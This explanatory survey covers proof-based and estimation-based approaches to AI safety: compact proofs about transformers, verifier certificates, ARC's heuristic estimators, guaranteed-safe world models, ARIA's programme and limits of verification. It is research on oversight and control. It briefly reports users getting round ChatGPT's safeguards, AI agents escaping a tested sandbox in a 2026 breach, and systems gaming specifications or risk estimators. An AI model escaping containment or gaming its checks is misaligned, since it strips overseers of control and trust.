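The sum of 100 numbers, each either 1 or −1, could be 100, but if the signs are random, it will usually be within about 20 of zero. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the signs cannot all be the same. Gross and colleagues identify this problem as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

The attention scores in the researchers' models come from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern, that larger numbers score higher, explains nearly all of the result. After the researchers removed this pattern and a few weaker ones, the remainder looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, roughly four times as much.

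Computing the figure of 1.85 means multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof has to avoid. A short proof can bound each matrix separately and combine the bounds, but this requires assuming that the four errors reinforce one another as much as possible.

| How the program bounds the noise | Largest possible effect | Steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| multiply out the matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
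| the researchers' best shortcut | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 43, the proof can't show that 60 gets more attention than 55. With a bound of 2,732, it can't even show that 63 gets more than 0, although the network handles both pairs correctly. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. In the worst case, errors have many more chances to build up in a network with many layers.

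### Rectangles under a curve

The models that find the largest number have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of simple units that makes up much of a typical language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that include an MLP and add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other.

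The network gives each possible answer c a score made of terms like cos(k(a + b − c)), for several frequencies k. Each term is largest when c is the correct sum. The MLP's units can only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Yip and colleagues found that each unit acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and that the exact area is

(2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

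They could then bound the MLP's error from the widths of the rectangles, without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The actual error in their main model is 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency, but the proved bounds are 48 to 70 per cent. They count any bound below 100 per cent as informative because it shows that the explanation captures something. However, the bounds apply only to the MLP's error and do not measure how often the whole network adds correctly.

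### An explanation as a certificate

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses a proof to help decide between rival explanations of networks that learn to combine reorderings of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, the network has to predict which reordering results from carrying them out one after the other.

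Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed instead that each unit sorts the reordering into families called cosets. Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were right about single units but did not fully explain how the units work together. Their account adds that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners.

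They turned the explanations into proofs with a verifier, a program that receives the weights and a text π that assigns each unit its role:

1. The verifier builds an ideal network that follows π exactly.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads in the ideal network.
3. It bounds how much the real network can differ from the ideal one.
4. It counts an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

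If the correct answer leads by 5 in the ideal network, and the difference between the ideal and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. Under the new explanation, the ideal network is so symmetrical that the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run is enough to find it.

The verifier must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation π is wrong. Anyone can therefore write the explanation, as with the certificates that Linux checks, and a bad one only leads to a weaker bound.

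Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, but proved nothing about roughly half. Many of these did not match the explanation on which the verifier was based, for instance because they lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. The failed proofs thus exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. A verifier based on the coset account proved nothing about any of the networks.

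That result doesn't refute the coset account, because researchers must choose how to turn an explanation into a verifier, and a poor choice can ruin the bound. A strong bound therefore supports an explanation much more than a weak bound counts against it. More common tests, in which researchers alter part of a network and observe the effect, can seem to support a false explanation. Wu and colleagues ran those tests on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity.

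A theorem can also describe what training produces. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for two-layer networks trained on the complete table of combinations. Wu and colleagues' verifier instead examines the weights of one finished network.

### Work on larger models

Gross and colleagues called it an open question whether their approach can scale, and said the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself can scale. For larger networks, researchers often start with a tool that represents the network's activity as a combination of many features, some of which people can name. A crosscoder does this across several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how someone could "in principle" build a compact proof from a crosscoder.

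The outline also shows that treating features separately would introduce error. A typical unit outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the unit outputs 1. A proof that treats the features separately would get 3 from the first and 0 from the second, totalling 3. The paper therefore defines a measure of how much features interact at the same unit. A crosscoder that scores well on this measure should be easier to use in a proof.

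Other researchers make narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns how to extend findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. Such a guarantee covers only that neighbourhood, while the theorems about the largest number cover every input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and to attach provable guarantees to the results. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines experiments on publicly available models with Lean formalizations.

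### Estimates instead of proofs

Running a model on 10,000 random sequences and counting the errors is a much simpler way to estimate average accuracy than a proof. If the true accuracy is 99.92 per cent, the estimate will usually be within 0.06 percentage points of it, far closer than the proved 95.3 per cent. But sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, 10,000 samples have only about a 1 per cent chance of including such an input.

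A heuristic argument uses the structure of the network, as a proof does, but produces an estimate. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), partly for questions about neural networks where they expect formal proof to be impossible. They treat two things as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For example, half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2 and a third by 3, so assuming independence gives an estimate of a sixth for both, which is right. The same assumption gives an eighth for 2 and 4, but the estimate rises to a quarter once someone points out that every multiple of 4 is even.

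Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever anyone adds to it, a heuristic estimate can change with each new argument, so it is hard to say what makes one good. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) looks for formal requirements, modelled on a law of probability under which a person's present estimate should equal the average estimate they expect to make later.

Gross and colleagues estimated the largest effect of the noise in the attention scores by filling the leftover matrices with random numbers of similar size. This gave about 1.31, while the true value was 1.85 and their best worst-case shortcut gave 5.67. The random estimate was closer, which gives an idea of the accuracy that could be gained. But it was too low, and a safety argument that relied on it would have been wrong. The gap between 1.31 and 1.85 was also too large to be chance, so the "noise"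 still contained some structure that nobody had described.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, turned in 2025 to the goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does, according to its *Competing with sampling*. Its researchers conjecture a "matching sampling principle": whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internal structure have estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling, and the team has moved on to simpler networks with random weights. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for such networks.

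ARC's eventual aim is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is low enough. ARC recognizes that the estimator must withstand adversarial pressure, since training could otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. Compact proofs avoid this problem because Q holds for all weights, so training can't raise a model's proved accuracy above its true accuracy.

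### What there is to read

Someone who receives a bound of 95.3 per cent can check it easily. The task is to output the largest number in a sequence, and every sequence counts equally. The proof leaves about 790,000 sequences unsettled. The model gets only about 13,000 wrong, but the proof doesn't identify them. If users mostly send sequences whose two largest numbers are close together, the average over all sequences will mislead them. Someone could recalculate the bound for those users from the program's separate tallies for different groups of sequences.

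The same template works for any behaviour that has a formula, such as "outputs the largest number". "Gives honest advice" has no formula, so people would have to write one, and they would face the same difficulties as in translating a refund policy. Claims about what an output causes in the world also need a model of the world.

C and Q are part of the trusted base but are less secure than a proof that a kernel has accepted. The paper presents Q in ordinary mathematical prose and only sketches the argument that the two-number program never overstates accuracy. An error there would do the same damage as SpecialJ's unsound typing rule. Q also applies to exact real numbers, while the computer rounds. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference but leave this to future work. Until someone does that and formalizes Q, the bounds rest on rigorous but informal mathematics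 and a computer calculation, which is a lower standard than the Riemann proof meets.

A wrong explanation can't make a sound program overstate the bound, so people can accept the bound without reading the explanation. They may want to read it for other reasons, such as predicting what the network will do when the task changes. It can help them only where the network has structure they can name, as in "It pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to." The remaining matrices have no known description shorter than their entries, and reading every entry would teach a reader nothing useful.

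A short proof may leave out even the readable part of an explanation. One of the short proofs by Gross and colleagues uses the fact that a single pattern dominates the attention scores. It doesn't depend on this pattern rising steadily with the size of the number, which is the most useful fact about the network for a person. Gross and colleagues warn that an automated search for compact proofs can't be expected to reveal it.

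## Safety proofs that rest on a model of the physical world

A household robot may choose the movement its designers intended and still knock someone over because that person stepped sideways. A theorem about the robot's neural network alone can't rule this out, because the proof also requires a mathematical description of the person, the floor and the brakes.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to supply guarantees based on such descriptions. Their approach has three parts:

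- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a formal definition of the effects that are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. The specification is that it never touches a person while moving. In the world model, people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot's sensors always detect them from 5 metres away. The robot needs at most 1.5 seconds to stop, including its reaction time, and covers at most 2 metres in that time, while a person can cover 3. So if it brakes as soon as anyone is 5 metres away,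 it stops in time.

This proof covers every path a person might take, so it doesn't depend on predicting which one they will choose. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI system.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can give comparable confidence. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The test would have to cover about three million miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, and by then other drivers may have started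 to behave differently around self-driving cars.

### Levels of world model, and what people audit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The last column applies their levels to the robot.

| Level | World model | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | videos of people walking |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can read | a network that predicts the next video frame |
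| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | many weighted theories of how people move |
| 3 | causal models that experts have audited in full | a readable model of walking, floors and brakes |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | braking distances derived from mechanics |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | the software never powers the wheels and the brakes together |

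A sound abstraction is a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the detailed one. "When braking, the robot slows by at least 2 metres per second every second" is a sound abstraction of the brakes if they are never weaker than that at any temperature or state of wear. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of model in its research agenda, but notes that such models "remain challenging to construct". A system can also combine a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

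Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. Near the bottom, a pool of human judges relies on intuition, or an AI system interprets rules written in English. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in small parts and people audit every part. At level 7, the specification covers everything people might want in any situation.

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. It starts with informal tests and moves on to automated searches for failures. Level 9 requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people can read the few hundred lines of the checker instead of the proof.

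People would therefore audit the world model, the specification and the checker, but would not have to read the AI system or the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as an advantage for democratic oversight, because regulators and the public can dispute a written assumption. They add that states that don't trust one another could check the same certificate, as they check compliance with nuclear treaties.

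### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for proofs

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI. They want to extend proof-carrying code to machines. A graphics chip would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesizer or a drone would operate only with a proof of safety. Secure hardware would enforce these rules and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Other rules would determine how people can change these rules, for example by voting.

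Under this plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI systems then turn them into ordinary code with a proof. Only the code goes into use. People control the specification, with help from AI, and no AI system may write the proof checker.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. They expected machine learning to transform theorem proving soon, and the many Lean proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 support that prediction. But those proofs were about mathematics and needed no model of the physical world.

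Part of the "only path" argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a malicious AI system may find. However, the axioms may allow situations that never occur. If they set no limit on how fast people move, nobody can prove that the robot stops in time, because the axioms allow someone to approach at 100 metres per second. Nobody moves that fast, so the missing proof does not reveal a real danger.

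The inference does hold for a computer that the axioms describe completely. Such a machine has finitely many states, so if no reachable state breaks the rule, a list of the reachable states is a proof. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, as Kang and Kim point out, and that is too many to list when n is large. A safe program may therefore have no proof short enough to find. This supports a weaker conclusion than "the only path", namely that engineers who want a proof should design the system to have a short one.

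### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put Dalrymple in charge of a programme to develop these ideas. The programme had £59 million and aimed to develop safety standards for transformational AI, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that people would build together with frontier AI. The gatekeeper would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing electricity grids or optimizing clinical trials.

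In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work just before applications closed. Dalrymple had concluded that he would probably not select any team. He now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities without a dedicated research team (ARIA, 2025). The programme concentrated instead on its software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

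Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist and a co-author of the 2024 paper, then took over from Dalrymple. In May 2026 the programme adopted her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now aims to provide quantitative guarantees that code, control systems and models produced by AI are correct, and ARIA is putting most emphasis on tools and cybersecurity. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Another call for proposals is meant to add a few more projects.

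The programme has produced a suite of tools, which ARIA plans to develop into open infrastructure. ARIA still lists demonstrations in areas such as energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as future work. The results it reports on these pages of its website do not include a gatekeeper for a power grid, so the programme has yet to test the most ambitious part of the 2024 proposal.

ARIA said it ended the machine-learning work because of the progress of frontier models. Its turn to cybersecurity also makes the modelling easier, because a world model for a program mainly has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, which is much less than a model of a hospital or a power grid has to cover.

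### Can anyone model enough of the world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a DNA synthesizer that refuses any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. This requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that building such a model would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage.

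Sceptics add that even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of whatever it models. For example, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a molecule's toxicity can't be worked out from physics alone, because it also depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer those facts from data and to allow for uncertainty.

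They also reply that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose that chance is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. A policy proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and about 14 per cent for 2,000. The formula is useful for short tasks, but ε has to come from outside the proof. If it comes from past observations, the guarantee again depends on the future resembling the past, and an adversary will look for situations where it doesn't.

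A narrower task can avoid most of the biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If people list the forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare strings of letters, and a proof that it rejects everything on the list is realistic. A new pathogen not on the list would still get through. Engineers can also make the model deliberately pessimistic, as with the robot that assumes anyone may walk straight at it, but that robot would never move in a crowded corridor.

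They also reply that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate along only one route to the goal, while a safety proof has to cover every route.

Proponents of these proofs finally reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them to get a strong guarantee. Nobody is close to doing so for novel pathogens.

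### What the specification leaves out

The robot's specification forbids contact while the robot is moving. A robot can comply and still block a fire exit, or stop abruptly in front of people, who then trip over it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Following a rule may usually coincide with safety, but may no longer do so once a capable system looks for the easiest way to satisfy the rule.

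The obvious alternative, a rule that forbids harm, is hard to specify. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but people disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice is harmful depends on what happens after someone follows it. A rule against advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Similarly, a software agent allowed to send ordinary requests to other computers could trigger an unknown bug, and a specification that ruled this out would have to describe the programs on all of those computers.

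Dalrymple and colleagues propose several stages of review. AI systems can criticize a draft specification and generate cases in which two drafts disagree, so people can decide which is right. The developers can then approve the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless they verify it again. During that period, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. If the robot's wheels slip, for example, a simpler backup controller can stop it. A self-driving car also needs such a backup, because switching off its controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

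Comparing drafts of a specification won't reveal something that every draft omits, just as Amazon's solver could not find a problem with denied boarding without a variable for it. Running the system for limited periods helps more with such omissions, because people can see what happened and correct the specification before the next period. This helps only if people can recover from the first failure, so it suits a household robot better than a machine that makes DNA.

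### Learned models and readable parts

People can't write a model of a whole city or economy by hand, so they would have to train one. A large trained model is as hard to read as the AI system it is supposed to help check, and it may make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. If people can't tell what the model assumes, they learn little from a safety proof that relies on it.

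To avoid this, Dalrymple and colleagues would have language models write the world model as a collection of probabilistic programs (programs that include chance). An expert on floors could read the part about floors and check that water lengthens the braking distance in the model. Other methods keep many candidate theories and weight them by the evidence, so that the system's predictions are less certain where there is little data.

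Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be easier to get than a readable AI system, and compare this with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for winning. But people invented the rules of chess, and those rules are complete, while nobody has a complete list of rules for what can happen in a kitchen. They accept that readability may sometimes reduce accuracy, and say that only experience can show whether the world model or the AI system is easier to make readable in a given field.

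Experts can reject a false part of a model, but they have more trouble noticing a missing one, such as the effect of spilled cooking oil. Checking each part separately also doesn't show that the parts are consistent with each other. One part may give a safe braking distance on a wet floor for new tyres, while another allows for worn tyres. If the model has a few dozen parts, a team could check the combinations that matter. For a model of an economy, people would need software to find the conflicts, and then they would have to trust or check that software.

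### A model of execution and a real machine

This gap between a model and the world also exists for an ordinary computer. Kang and Kim write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x, has broken the rule within s steps". The claim that P never breaks the rule is then

for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s)

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, like the one Necula and Lee wrote for their checksum loop. If an agent has spent nothing at the start, and no step can take its total spending above a limit of 2,000 euros, it will never exceed that limit, however long it runs.

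The inputs and steps in this claim belong to a mathematical model of how the program runs. In Appel's definition of a processor, for example, reading from memory leaves the memory unchanged. On some real memory chips, rapidly reading the same row many times can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer. A proof based on Appel's definition remains valid, but the chip doesn't behave as the definition assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

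Kang and Kim conclude that a safety proof depends on its checker, axioms and definitions, as any formal proof does, and also on the link between the model and the machine. This link, which they call the schema, determines which channels of the real system count as inputs and which events count as violations. Because the schema isn't a premise of the proof, no proof can show that it is wrong, so people have to compare the model with the machine. Kang and Kim's example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested sandbox by a route its designers had not accounted for.

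So the proof applies to the machine only if the machine can't do anything the model excludes. Engineers can prove part of this by showing that the processor's circuit design follows its instruction set, and that a model of the transistors follows the circuit design. A level 4 world model would do the same on a larger scale. Each such proof moves the remaining assumption closer to physics, where the theories are best tested, but engineers still have to measure a particular chip to check whether it matches the last model.

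A buyer also has to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. Checking this may require taking the machine apart, and the design documents needed for the inspection could help an attacker. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper detection would help show that nobody has altered the machine since an inspector approved it, if the sensors work and the first inspection was sound.

Better testing by AI doesn't close the gap in the proof either. Kang and Kim prove that any search for violations that always stops, however well a model guides it, will miss the violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. They call a system that has only passed tests at best a "lucky guesser", because they define a claim as either proved or not assured at all. In practice, a sandbox that has withstood months of expert attacks is more likely to be secure than an untested one, although it hasn't been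 proved secure.

### What complexity does and doesn't rule out

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on verification that applies even to single actions. He combines an input, the system's output and the policy into one record x, and uses P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.

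Hasan's theorem is about any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list. If n is large enough, T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The argument adapts one by Gregory Chaitin. Suppose T proves such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could search T's proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. Writing down n takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. A program of roughly 10,000 bits would then print x, a record that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

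Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem concerns proofs that x both complies and is complex, and the obstacle comes entirely from proving complexity. Suppose the policy is that the robot's speed must not exceed 2 metres per second, and x contains hours of video and a chosen speed of 1.5 metres per second. T can prove that x complies by comparing the two speeds, however complex the video is. T may be unable to prove that the video is complex, but safety doesn't depend on that proof.

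If a program can decide whether a record complies, a theory with ordinary arithmetic can reproduce the program's calculation. The theory can therefore prove every true case in principle, though the calculation may take too long to be practical.

Hasan's conclusion does hold for some policies, for a different reason. Suppose the output is a program, and the policy is that the program must never break a rule on any input. If T could prove every true case, we could find all the safe programs by listing T's proofs and all the unsafe ones by running them. Doing both at once would decide whether any given program is safe, which Kang and Kim show to be impossible under mild assumptions. Some safe programs therefore have no safety proof in T. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely many, we could add the fact that each is safe to T as an axiom. Only finitely many records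 have a complexity below any given bound, so some of these exceptions have a complexity above it.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof. The limit still applies, because if T can't prove a claim, there is no proof in T to attach. People can move to a stronger theory that does prove it, but then they have to accept its extra axioms. Certificates for single actions are useful because they cover claims that are easier to prove. The robot can show by a short calculation, even in a complicated room, that its next movement keeps it 5 metres from everyone its sensors have detected. Whether 5 metres is enough for safety still depends on the world model.
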